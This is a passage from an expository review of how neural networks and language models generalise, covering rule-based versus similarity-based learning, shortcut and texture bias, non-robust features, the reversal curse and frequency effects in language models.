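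When the old cases were in the prompt, the small transformers generalised by resemblance, even though a rule would have solved their training tasks equally well. The researchers then tested a language model with 70 billion weights, describing the objects in words and labelling them with nonsense words. To measure how far it used a rule, they compared its answers with a baseline in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The model relied more on the predictive feature than it did in the baseline, so it was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion generalised almost purely by resemblance.

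Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language rewards rule-like generalisation and that only larger models learn to generalise this way. Their results with small transformers fit this explanation, since suitable pretraining made the models use the rule but enlarging them alone did not.

These results do not establish a general law that models generalise by rule from what they learn in their weights and by resemblance from what they learn in a prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that language models generalised better on average from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. Its review of earlier work also notes that researchers disagree about how deep the difference between the two kinds of learning goes.

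### Copying an ending

A more recent experiment puts a similar choice to 17 language models. In Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, each prompt defines endings for made-up words, for instance *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It then gives three examples:

- one small gib is *gib-il-um*
- many small voks are *vok-il-nak*
- one big zud is *zud-or-um*

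The model has to give the word for "many big wugs". Following the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings used for the big zud gives *wug-or-um*. The endings change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't have memorised them.

Six models strongly preferred the copied form, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, followed the definitions. The trend with size that Chan and colleagues found evidently doesn't extend to comparisons between model families, at least on this task.

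Yang and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to individual parts of the prompt. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the zud's *-um* shifted the preference about twice as much as blocking the word "many" in the question. In the models that followed the definitions, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking *-um*. In saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from during training, the copied ending had more influence at first, and the requested value overtook it between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a choice of four answers did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

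The test is a limited measure of resemblance because it detects only copying from one particular example. Yang and colleagues treat the zud as the closest example because it shares the first requested feature. But the voks share the second, so a learner that weighed both features equally would be as likely to answer *wug-or-um* as *wug-il-nak*.

### Holes in an addition table

Another way to test whether a model relies on resemblance is to remove similar examples from its training data and see whether it still answers correctly. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this with addition in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They took a table of all sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99, removed a block of 441 sums around 50 + 50, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the rest. Every number in the block still appeared in other training sums.

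GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the block but failed in the middle, leaving a hole in the map of its accuracy. The training set without the block still contained more than 95% of the table, and the model got every remaining sum right after training on a random 70%, so the amount of data wasn't the problem. Holes also appeared when the researchers moved the block, and on other tasks such as addition in base 9. When they shrank the block to a side of 10, the hole disappeared.

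Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, meaning that accuracy depends on having similar cases in training. This differs from copying the nearest training example. The training sum nearest to 40 + 50 is 39 + 50, so a model that copied its answer would give 89 and be wrong even at the edge of the block. GPT-2 did something more flexible, but it only worked close to familiar sums.

When the model wrote out the intermediate steps, digit by digit, it failed on different sums. It now got 42 + 43 right but 47 + 48 wrong. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, where the 1 is a carry, and no training sum contained that step. Whether the model got an unfamiliar sum right therefore depended on whether it had seen each step in training.

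The results are less clear for pretrained models. Llama-2-7B is more than fifty times larger than GPT-2, but it still left holes when the researchers trained it from scratch on base-9 addition. It scored 30% on the missing block, against 92% on a random selection of unseen sums. The pretrained version, fine-tuned on the same task, left no obvious hole. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, the hole came back. Pretraining had evidently helped with familiar digits, but not by giving the model a general ability to extract the rule from examples. Hu and colleagues do not conclude that the version without a hole used a rule, because the missing sums may have appeared in its pretraining data, or it may depend on cases that aren't neighbours in the table.

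They also gave GPT-3.5 worked examples of base-9 addition in the prompt, five of them differing from the question in one digit and five chosen at random. The similar examples contributed more to its accuracy. This test covered only 14 sums that the model could rarely solve without help.

### Which training video does a model follow?

The training examples closest to a new addition problem are easy to find in a table of sums, but in physics, which examples are closest depends on whether an object's speed or its colour matters more. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video-generating models on simulated scenes of simple shapes moving in two dimensions. The motion obeyed known laws of classical mechanics, such as the law of inertia, so the researchers could compare each generated video with the correct one.

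Kang and colleagues found that their video models generalised perfectly to new videos from the training distribution but failed on out-of-distribution ones. Scaling up improved results on new combinations of familiar elements. In unfamiliar cases, the models mimicked the closest training example instead of applying a general law. Colour counted most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

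Suppose a model has learned from red balls and blue squares and must continue a video of a blue ball. If it follows this order, it will treat the ball like a blue square. The order is nearly backwards for a law of motion, because an object's motion depends on its velocity and not its colour. A measure of similarity suited to physics would exclude colour, and copying the closest example by that measure would produce much smaller errors. The failure therefore involves both the copying and the choice of what to copy. The abstract doesn't separate the two, and attributes the failure to the models' inability to find general rules.

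### When every near neighbour is wrong

The best counter-evidence comes from a task on which resemblance must fail. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses the XOR of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one bit reverses the answer. If a learner knows the output for every pattern except 111, the three patterns closest to 111 all have output 0, but the correct answer is 1.

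| Bits that differ from 111 | Patterns | Their output | Their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 011, 101, 110 | 0 | Wrong |
| Two | 001, 010, 100 | 1 | Right |
| Three | 000 | 0 | Wrong |

Let w1, w2 and w3 be the weights of a vote at distances one, two and three. The wrong votes add up to 3w1 + w3 and the right ones to 3w2, so

wrong − right = 3w1 − 3w2 + w3 = 3(w1 − w2) + w3.

If the weights are positive and don't grow with distance, the first term is at least zero and the second is greater than zero, so the wrong answer always scores higher. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which fall exponentially as in Shepard's law, the wrong answer scores 1.625 and the right one 0.75. Gray proves that choosing the weights by kernel regression with the most common kernel, the Gaussian, also gets the missing entry wrong, for any number of bits.

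Gray then trained two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update together in steps. Each cell's next value was the XOR of its current value and its two neighbours' values. The transformers had to predict four consecutive steps, but the loss excluded every cell where the hidden pattern occurred, so they never received the correct output for that pattern.

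The information reached them through later steps. Suppose a network predicts 0 where the hidden pattern should give 1. The loss doesn't include this error, but the network's first-step predictions are its input for the second step. There the false 0 affects three cells and flips each of them if everything else is right. The loss includes most of these cells, so gradient descent can trace their errors back to the false 0. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step leaves the hidden outputs undetermined, while two steps determine them completely.

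Gray hid each of the eight patterns in turn and did ten training runs for each. After 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, 8 of the 80 runs had recovered the hidden entry, all for just two of the patterns. Gray retrained the networks for the other six patterns for 220 epochs, and 47 of those 60 runs succeeded, though only 4 of the 10 runs with pattern 111 hidden did.

Of the 80 shorter runs, the 72 that failed got the hidden entry wrong almost every time, as a similarity vote would. Accuracy on that entry averaged 10.6% over all 80 runs, and a run counted as a success only if it reached 70%, so the failed runs must have averaged 4% or less. Guessing would give about 50%. Resemblance may not be the reason, though, because a preference for simple formulas would produce the same errors. A formula that lets pairs of bits interact, but not all three at once, can fit the seven visible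 patterns exactly, and it gets the eighth wrong.

To test whether the later steps were essential, Gray trained other transformers to predict only one step. They scored about 63% on the hidden patterns, no better than always guessing the most common output, while transformers trained on four steps scored 97%. But this comparison used a different automaton, with five-cell neighbourhoods and 8 of 32 patterns hidden, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

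Gray, who works at the company Kortical, is the sole author of this preprint about very small models. It shows that a transformer can give answers that a similarity vote on raw inputs cannot, but not how often large language models do so. The title also overstates the result. The transformers never saw the missing output, but they did receive evidence about it, which the similarity methods in the proof had no means of using.

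The proof also covers only similarity between the raw bits, or between embeddings that preserve their distances. In the successful runs, resemblance did predict the right answer when it was measured on features learned in training. Gray took the features that the trained transformer had computed for a cell and its two neighbours, and let the nearest cases by those features vote. The vote was right 72% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% on the raw bits.

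## What decides which features count as resemblance?

Gray's similarity vote failed on the raw bits but mostly succeeded on the features that the transformer had computed for the same cases. Any two inputs are alike in some respect, so resemblance for a network depends on which features it has learned and how heavily it weights each one. The labels alone rarely determine those features and weights, because several features usually predict the labels and the training method favours some over others.

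### Why easy features win

Suppose a model must label objects +1 or −1 using their colour and shape. Colour has the value 3 or −3, and shape has the value 1 or −1. Their signs always match the label, so either feature alone predicts it perfectly. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero.

1. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error times the size of its feature, so the colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight.
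2. The colour value is also three times as large, so colour's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast.
3. Training stops when the two contributions add up to the label. For an object labelled +1, colour then supplies 0.9 and shape 0.1.

If a new object has colour −3 and shape 1, the output is −0.8, so the prediction follows colour. Shape was also a perfect predictor in training, but once the colour weight had removed most of the error, little remained to increase the shape weight. The kernel similarity of two objects is the sum of their colour product and their shape product. Colour counts nine times as much in this sum because its values are three times as large, whether or not it is the right feature.

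In a deep network, a feature can also be easy because it takes little computation to extract. Researchers call the preference for such features simplicity bias. Harshay Shah and colleagues tested it in 2020 with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Shuffling the digits reduced the trained networks' accuracy to about chance, but shuffling the photographs made almost no difference, because the networks had learned next to nothing about cars and trucks. In other experiments, the bias persisted even when the simple feature predicted the label less well than the complicated one. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) attributes the brittleness of current vision networks to a similar preference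 for spurious features that a weighted sum can separate.

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on an easy feature that works in training but fails in use. Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a toy example in their 2020 review of shortcut learning. A small network learned to tell stars from moons, but in training the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It later classified stars in the moons' corners as moons. How easy a feature is to learn depends on how the input is encoded. The location rule is easy to learn from pixels, because the network can add up the brightness in two corners and subtract the brightness in the other two. It would be harder to learn from height and left-right position, because in those terms it is an XOR.

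### Waterbirds

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a standard test of shortcuts, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a land bird. In the training data, about 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
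| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 73% | Right |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 4% | Wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | Wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | Right |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, but would get every image in the worst group wrong. Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way reached 60.0% accuracy on its worst group of test images and 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted by their shares of the training data. So the network had learned something about birds, but it relied on the background enough to fail often when the background didn't match the bird.

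The average hides this because there are so few waterbirds on land. Getting 40% of them wrong lowers average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The imbalance also affects training. Once the network can classify most images by their background, only the 240 exceptions still push its weights towards using the bird, and a large network can fit those by memorising them.

### Texture and shape

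Image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs can rely on an object's outline or its surface. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouettes of objects with surface textures taken from other objects. In further tests without conflicting textures, rearranging a silhouette while keeping its local edges cut human accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes all along the contour greatly reduced the networks' accuracy but had little effect on people's.

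A year later, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 about 22%. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless for identifying objects, chose the shape about 81% of the time.

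That percentage can mislead because it leaves out images where the network's answer matches neither shape nor texture. Suppose one network answers by shape on 20% of the images, by texture on 5%, and is wrong on the rest. Its shape bias is 80%. Another answers by shape on 60% and by texture on 40%, so its shape bias is only 60%, although it recognises shapes three times as often. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* objects that such tests measure shape only relative to texture, when a model might use both. A 2025 reply to Geirhos, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time. It concluded that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, mainly use local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. This fits what Baker and colleagues saw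 when they altered the edges. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, had also found that rearranging animal silhouettes while preserving their local features made recognition worse for people but not for networks.

The newest large comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a German news agency report, the alterations included:

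- black silhouettes with nothing inside them
- patches of texture, such as fur, with no visible outline
- images packed with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and all did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks did not. Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) lists crossword puzzles, window grilles and chain mail among the networks' answers for cats and butterflies.

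The crosses set one cue against another, so alone they show only which cue the networks favour. The plain silhouettes are better evidence of a weakness with shape because they contain no competing texture, but they are also unlike most photographs, which may explain some of the deficit. Networks trained on both images and text had more human-like scores overall, but lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested that shape alone.

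Researchers disagree about whether training data or architecture causes texture bias in convolutional networks. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, Kayyam (2026) argues that more data will not eliminate the bias in networks that process an image in a single forward pass. Several results suggest that data matter a good deal. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures and found that shading reduced the networks' texture bias, and that fine-tuning on images with uninformative textures reduced it further. But shading helped the networks most from familiar viewpoints and people most from unusual ones, so networks and people probably used it differently.

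In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that networks fine-tuned on photographs of faces barely transferred to a task that required the geometry of the face, while networks fine-tuned on faces without texture transferred readily to textured ones. Removing texture forces a network to learn geometry, which it can succeed without when trained on photographs. Training on emotion as well as identity also reduced texture bias, even when the faces were coloured and textured.

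Architecture seems to matter too. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes single-pass networks that at first failed to join separate pieces of a contour. They did much better after the researchers changed the training data and made each successive layer take in a larger part of the image. This suggests that such networks can join contours, but it doesn't show that changing the data alone would have been enough.

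### Features that people do not notice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In one case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up. If a classifier sums 3,072 pixel values with weights of +1 or −1, moving every pixel by 0.01 to match the sign of its weight raises the total by about 31.

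Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts how results by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 upset the view, held by many researchers, that networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they had fitted noise in their training sets. In the definitions Ilyas and colleagues gave, the label y is +1 or −1, and f(x) is the number that a feature assigns to image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted small change to each image. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

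Their main experiment isolated the non-robust features:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say cat.
2. Alter the photograph slightly until a trained network labels it a cat.
3. Store it with the label "cat", though it still looks like a dog to people.
4. Train a new network only on images made this way, and test it on ordinary photographs.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new network classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly. In a harsher version, all the images in a class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible features would get ordinary photographs systematically wrong. The new network still classified about 44% correctly, so the faint patterns must have contained information about real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed the non-robust features from training images, networks became harder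 to fool but less accurate. Shared features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another into giving the same wrong label.

Buckner asks whether such features are mistakes or a different but valid way for things to be alike. People are not the only possible judges of likeness, since many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see markings on plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Quine defended our sense of similarity only on the grounds that it had worked, so by his standard another that predicts at least as well could be valid too. Buckner speculates that similar features, spread across a whole protein, may help networks predict how proteins fold.

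But usefulness doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the object. Buckner adds artifacts to the usual choice between signal and noise. A lens flare tells a viewer where the light was, although the lens partly created it. On one of his cycling routes, flickering light through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, which predicted that forest perfectly and was no part of it. He proposes three ways to identify artifacts in networks:

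- trace which design choices produce which features
- check whether networks of very different designs find the same feature
- check whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world

The last check is hard to apply to photographs, since no edit to a photograph, visible or invisible, changes the animal. Buckner thinks it may be too strict for some sciences. He also takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, which is not part of the definition. A faint watermark could be legible to people and still vanish after a small change to the image. The experiment does refute the idea that these features are all noise. They are a valid basis for prediction on ordinary photographs, but they fail once someone can change them without changing the object.

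### A guarantee for rules that use few features

Simplicity bias looks harmful in these cases, but a preference for simple rules can also protect a model. Aaronson and colleagues prove this for one kind of simplicity, which they call sparsity. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n available features. Let f be the true rule, h the learned rule, and A the set of features that either one uses. The theorem requires enough training examples, m:

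m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

C is a constant, ε is the tolerated error rate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The term d is the VC dimension of the permitted rules on k features, which is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. If f is k-sparse, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h that fits the training data has an error of at most ε. This holds on any test distribution where the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training, even if all other features change arbitrarily.

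The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If those features keep their joint distribution, disagreements are as frequent in testing as in training, and a classical theorem bounds their frequency in training. The term k log n appears because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles this term.

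A learned rule can fail even when the features in the true rule stay the same. In the red-pixel case, the true rule is x₁ (cat or dog), but the learned rule is x₁ XOR x₂, where x₂ is the pixel. The learned rule is always wrong on yellow corners, even if the distribution of x₁ is unchanged. Requiring one-feature rules would exclude the XOR rule, but not a wrong rule that uses only one feature. If every waterbird in training were on water, "background" and "bird" would both be one-feature rules that fit, and the guarantee would not cover a test set that paired birds and backgrounds differently.

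Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with US census data. They trained models on Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns each model used. The table gives selected results, averaged over five runs, with both income classes weighted equally.

| Columns used | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
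|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 barely changed the score in California but lowered it by more than nine points in Texas. Models with very few columns did worse in both states. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association, because they compared the columns one at a time and the theorem concerns their joint distribution. Some columns stood for categories found only in California and were zero for every Texan, which may explain part of the drop.

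### Rotated coordinates

Sparsity depends on the features used to describe the data. Replacing x₁ and x₂ with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 turns the axes by 45 degrees and reverses one of them. This loses no information, but x₁ is now (u + v)/√2, so a rule that used only x₁ now uses both u and v. With n features, a rotation can spread a one-feature rule over all n.

To remove this dependence, Aaronson and colleagues count directions instead of features. A rule is a k-subspace junta if it depends on the input only through k weighted sums. Rotating the data changes the weights but not the number of sums. The same kind of guarantee holds if the training and test distributions match along all the directions that f and h use.

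For broad classes of these rules, however, the bound on the VC dimension grows in proportion to n instead of log n, and such growth is provably unavoidable even for simple ones. Going from a thousand features to a million now multiplies that term by about a thousand. The rule applied to the sums also needs some restriction, because with an endlessly repeating square wave, a single weighted sum can fit any labels on an arbitrarily large set of points, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

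### Does a preference for few features answer "grue"?

Aaronson and colleagues apply their account to Goodman's riddle by giving the learner two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the kind of stone, while the grue version also needs the time, so a learner that prefers fewer features chooses green. With the same preference, Goodman's speaker of "grue" and "bleen" chooses grue.

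Counting directions does not help either, because in each language the other language's colour word depends on two directions. Rotations cover only re-descriptions that use weighted sums, and no weighted sum can express the XOR that translates between green and grue. Aaronson and colleagues openly start from the premise that the world reaches us through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels.

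Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that the difficulty with invented colour words also arises in arithmetic. They take whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and three observations in which the output equals the input, at 4, 8 and 11. The rule f₁(x) = x fits these observations and predicts 0 for an input of 0. The rule f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, but predicts 9. Each rule belongs to a small family with 361 members. The family containing f₁ is the straight lines, and the one containing f₂ is made by adding a straight line to x³ − 4x². Learning theory's case for choosing a small family therefore doesn't settle which of the two to choose.

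Ebtekar and colleagues also raise a problem for Quine's appeal to natural selection. Imagine a population in which every possible rule is equally common, and a creature survives each day only if its rule gives the right answer. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors' rules are right about those three but no better than chance on a new one. Selection improves predictions only if the population already favours some rules over others. They therefore propose preferring rules that are short to state given the information a learner already has, so that simplicity depends on the learner but is not arbitrary.

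For an image classifier, people have already settled part of the question through the design of the camera. A camera has a channel for green light but none for grue, so a rule about green doesn't have to refer to time. Cameras have no channel for "waterbird", so the network has to build that feature from pixels, and gradient descent may build "water" first. The theorem doesn't cover this step because it takes the list of features as given.

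## How far do language models follow the frequency and order of their training text?

A language model learns from which words appear near each other in text, and in what order. At each position in a training passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so gradient descent raises that token's probability after those words. Learning from nearby words is a textual counterpart of Hume's contiguity, but it has a direction, because the model always predicts later words from earlier ones.

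We can predict two weaknesses from this. Accuracy should fall as a task or an answer becomes rarer in the training text, even if the rare version is no harder, because the model has trained on fewer examples of it. And a fact that appears in the training text in one order may be unavailable in the other, because predicting B after A is a different task from predicting A after B. A model that had learned a general procedure, or stored each fact in a form it could use in either order, would have neither weakness.

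### Facts learned in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested the prediction about order with invented facts, which could not have been in any model's earlier training text. One was that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that order can vary. They then asked the model, in new wordings, about the facts that had appeared in only one order.

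When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time and the right description from a name 50.0% of the time. In the opposite order, it scored 0.1% or less. It also gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so it had not learned the reversed facts even partially. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama model failed in the same way, and training on a much larger set of facts didn't help.

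GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation based on how the weights change:

1. When the model trains on "A is B", the loss depends on the probability of B after A.
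2. The update may therefore alter how the model represents A, so that this representation carries information about B.
3. The loss does not depend on predicting A after B, so the update has no reason to add information about A to the representation of B.

Probability theory also doesn't require "B is A" to become more likely when "A is B" does, because the two are different strings and a text could contain one without the other. But people often state a fact both ways, so a learner that had picked up this regularity would assign a higher probability to "B is A" after seeing "A is B".

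The reversal curse disappears when the fact "A is B" is in the prompt, because attention can then connect the B in the question to the earlier B and the A beside it. Ordinary training probably gives models practice at this, since one document often states the same fact in both orders. A model that writes out its reasoning could in principle recall a fact forwards and then reverse it, but only if it first produced A. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son contains little to lead the model to Tom Cruise.

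Tests of reversal also need to use a proper inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Every cat is an animal" doesn't imply that every animal is a cat, so a model that doesn't reverse it has made no mistake.

### Do the remedies produce a two-way fact?

Several remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

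*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) narrowed down the cause by using controlled data to separate a model's ability to handle inverse relations, such as parent and child, from its bias towards the order it was trained on. The models could handle the inverse relations, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training objectives that reduce the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict A. Their measurements inside the models were consistent with the two directions being stored separately, and they found little evidence of a single fact that the model could use in both. If they are right, these objectives mostly train the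 missing direction directly rather than teach the model to infer it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. A change to the fine-tuning data raised a small model's success on reversals from near zero, though only to 50%. They see this as a way to encourage models to learn higher-level rules with little extra effort.

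### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction about frequency on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their eleven tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People online often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times more common in Internet text than rot-2, a shift of two. Both can be decoded by counting back the right number of letters, but both models decoded rot-13 much more accurately than rot-2.

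The wrong answers were sometimes fluent English. Given the rot-12 encoding of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. To vary the likelihood, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the least likely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most likely sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the least likely. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

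Bayes' rule suggests why. The most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is the probability of the cipher text given a particular message, and the second is how common that message is in general. For a cipher with a known shift, the first factor is 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other, so the second should make no difference. But suppose a network's estimates of the first factor are slightly wrong, at 0.9 for the correct word "emir" and 0.1 for "emit". If "emit" is 20 times as common, multiplying each estimate by the word's relative frequency gives 0.9 for "emir" and 2 for "emit", so the network answers "emit". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models performed this calculation, not that they actually do.

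### What reasoning training changed

These models are now old, and the researchers mostly used simple prompts. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering.

Task rarity affected o1-preview much less than earlier models. On the original tests, it did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. But its scores were often too close to 100% to show a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the hidden sentence was less likely. Even when accuracy was the same, a rare task could use more tokens. The model formed acronyms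 almost perfectly from both first letters and second letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy, which on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The researchers suggest that a model may favour likely text while it writes its reasoning, or favour chains of reasoning that end in a likely answer. In newer models, either effect may be visible only on harder problems.

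Explicit instructions can partly make up for a task being rare in the training text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that generates written strategies for a task. On shift ciphers, these strategies helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they included instructions for wrapping around from one end of the alphabet to the other. The method also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at low reasoning effort.

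### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Rare ciphers test whether a model can apply a procedure in a less common form. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on less common versions of 11 kinds of task, including addition in base 9, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

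A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. As a check, the models also answered an easy question that depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. Even so, all the models did substantially worse on the main tasks under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. They seemed to have some general skill and some that worked only under the usual conditions.

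The addition results help to separate the effect of frequency from that of resemblance. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in text because programmers use them. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, as expected if accuracy depends on frequency. But on guitar and ukulele chords, GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one, although a popular alternative guitar tuning was an exception. Resemblance to the usual case therefore seems to matter too, at least for some tasks.

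The altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But inherent difficulty can't easily explain why base 16, with six extra digits, was easier than base 11.

Training on reasoning problems doesn't necessarily remove the gap. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, both trained by reinforcement learning, on problems with contrary-to-fact rules. The model with 7 billion weights scored 41.2% on these problems, compared with 74.8% on a balanced test set. The model with 3 billion scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2%. In their written reasoning, the models often went back to the familiar rule. Much bigger models may not show equally large drops.

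### New names and numbers in old problems

A milder change is to alter a problem's details but keep its rule. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a widely used public test, into templates. They filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers and tested 25 models. If a model had memorised the originals, it should do worse on the new versions.

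Another version included a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
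|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
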